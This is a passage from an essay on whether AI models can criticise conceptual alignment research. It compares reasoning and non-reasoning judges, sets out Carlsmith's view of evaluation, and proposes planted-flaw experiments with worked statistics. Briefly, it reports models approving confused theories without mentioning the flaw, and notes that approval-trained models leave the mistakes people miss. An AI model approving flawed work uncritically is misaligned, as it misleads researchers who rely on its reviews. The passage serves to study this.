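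In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of judges on LMCA. Each pair was the same model with and without "thinking", the extended reasoning it does before it answers. Thinking reduced the ranking error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. Most of the changes were small compared with the uncertainty of about 0.02 on each error. For Opus 4.1 the error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, but for Sonnet 4 it rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues' best guess was that models learn this kind of thinking on problems with easily verified answers, and that it doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

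In 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reported a larger benefit from reasoning before rating. Opus 4.8's error fell 23%, from 0.065 when it rated immediately to 0.050 when it reasoned first. The much smaller Qwen model's error fell 8%.

However, the two comparisons differ. In 2025, the judges without thinking could still write an analysis before giving their scores. Opus 4, for example, wrote several paragraphs of analysis before giving the Aunt Dahlia critique a mistaken rating. The 2026 test compared reasoning with no reasoning at all. Perhaps some written analysis has always helped and more of it adds little, in which case the models need not have changed.

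TASTE provides better evidence of change, because it varied how long the same model reasoned. Fable 5 rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both settings. Twelve percentage points is only about 11 of the 92 pairs, and models generally gained less from extra effort when the prompt asked for their own judgement. Longer reasoning probably now helps the best models somewhat, but it doesn't reliably make a poor judge good. An author probably loses little by using the highest setting.

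### Can anyone evaluate conceptual work?

All of these tests assume that somebody can recognise good criticism. Carlsmith argues that how well people can do this depends on the kind of research. In some work, they only have to check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was informative, but they can settle many disputes with further experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith considers the human record there fairly weak, because disagreements in philosophy, politics and forecasting last so long.

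Carlsmith still sees some hope for evaluation, because philosophers often agree that an objection is forceful even when they disagree about the answer. His plan is to automate empirical alignment research first, then use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest of alignment research. He suggests, for example, putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether AI help lets those people catch them.

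A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that normal science depends on conceptual work too. The commenter had looked up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found figures of about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both. The commenter thought the lower figure was the time the neurotransmitter took to leave the gap between the cells, and that the researchers had wrongly assumed it left by being reabsorbed. Carlsmith replies that noticing such an error takes conceptual thinking, but that scientists could then test for it, so it isn't conceptual research in his sense.

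The commenter also considers asking a model whether a paper is missing a key idea. If the model names one, you can usually check whether it is right, but if it answers that the paper looks good, you can't check that nothing is missing. The commenter reports that models sometimes approve of a confused theory without mentioning the confusion.

Carlsmith answers that other fields will face much the same difficulty, though he still expects alignment to be somewhat harder. The comparison seems right up to a point, since a clean review of an experimental paper doesn't prove that the paper is sound either. But later experiments may expose a mistake that reviewers missed, while a missing idea in a conceptual argument can go unnoticed for years. Bowkis and colleagues add that training a model to win human approval makes this worse, because the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that people are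 least likely to catch.

A planted-flaw test can partly answer the commenter, because it measures how often a model stays silent when something is wrong. Suppose half of an author's drafts have a serious flaw, and a model reports one in 60% of the flawed drafts and 10% of the sound ones. If the model finds nothing, the chance that the draft is flawed falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

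When the model reports no flaws, that is therefore only weak evidence that there are none. The calculation covers only flaws like the planted ones, and researchers can't plant a flaw that consists of missing an idea nobody has had yet. The commenter's objection still holds for flaws of that kind.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of the common view would compare how well one model criticises empirical and conceptual alignment texts that are otherwise similar.

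1. Collect pairs of unpublished texts of similar length on the same subject. One might report an experiment on whether some training method makes models less deceptive, and the other might argue about whether the method would still work on more capable models.
2. Make two copies of each text. In one, change a few words so that a load-bearing step fails. In the other, make a harmless change of the same size, so that clumsy editing doesn't give the flaw away.
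3. Have experts confirm each flaw and rate its centrality. Keep only pairs in which the two ratings are close, for instance within 0.1.
4. Ask the model to review each copy in a separate conversation, with the same prompt and the same limit on the number of objections. Have human experts review some of the copies too, with no expert seeing both versions of a text.
5. Rewrite all the reviews in one style and give them to other experts, who don't know which copy a review is about or whether a person wrote it. The rewriting matters because, as Cooper and colleagues note, it is often obvious that a model wrote a critique.
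6. For each kind of text, count how often reviewers identified the planted flaw and how often they alleged a fatal flaw in a sound copy.

Human reviewers are needed for comparison because equally central flaws may not be equally hard to find. If a model and human reviewers both found 60% of the empirical flaws but 40% of the conceptual ones, that would mean the conceptual flaws were harder to find. If the humans instead found 60% of both, the common view that models are worse at criticising conceptual research would have good support. Reliably detecting a difference between 60% and 40% would take nearly 100 flawed texts of each kind, which helps to explain why nobody has run this comparison.

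The same materials could also separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on checkable tasks | Include conceptual texts with flaws that a calculation would expose | The model does better on these, but people do not |
| Public reviews | Add empirical papers from a field with private reviews | The model does worse on these, but people do not |
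| Unclear texts | Define the key terms and state the conclusion plainly | The gap shrinks |
| Unstated background | Add a page of background for the reviewer | The gap shrinks |
| Weak agreement | Look separately at flaws that every expert accepts | The gap disappears for these flaws |

The design can only include planted flaws that experts agree are flaws, which excludes many of the disputes that make conceptual research difficult. This bias would be hard to remove. A model might be good at finding agreed flaws, such as an equivocation or a missing premise, and still be poor at judging whether a definition of agency is right.

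### A version for your own drafts

A researcher can run a smaller test in a few days with the help of a colleague.

1. Choose 20 passages from old, unpublished conceptual drafts, each with a step that the conclusion depends on. Do the same for empirical drafts if you want to compare the two.
2. Ask the colleague to break that step in one copy of each passage, make a harmless change in another, and keep a record of the flaws.
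3. Give the model every copy in a new conversation, always with the same prompt. Ask for the most serious flaw, and allow it to answer that there is none.
4. Before looking at the answers, decide what counts as finding the flaw. A sensible rule is that the model must identify the broken step and explain why it fails.
5. Have the colleague remove the model's name, shuffle the answers and score them with you. Count the false alarms on the sound copies as well.

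Suppose the model finds 12 of the 20 flaws, or 60%. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion p out of n, known as the Wilson interval, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If a model found 12 of 20 flaws in the conceptual passages, the 95% Wilson interval for its true detection rate would be about 39% to 78%. If it also found 16 of 20 flaws in the empirical passages, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −8 to +44. A researcher could easily see a gap of that size even if the true rates were equal.

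The test is better at revealing large failures. A model that finds 3 of 20 flaws is clearly not catching most of them, whatever its exact rate. The test can also compare two models, because both can review the same passages. Suppose a new model finds six flaws that the old one missed, and misses none that the old one found. If the two were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur only about 3% of the time. The passages should stay off the public internet, so that later models don't learn the answers in training.
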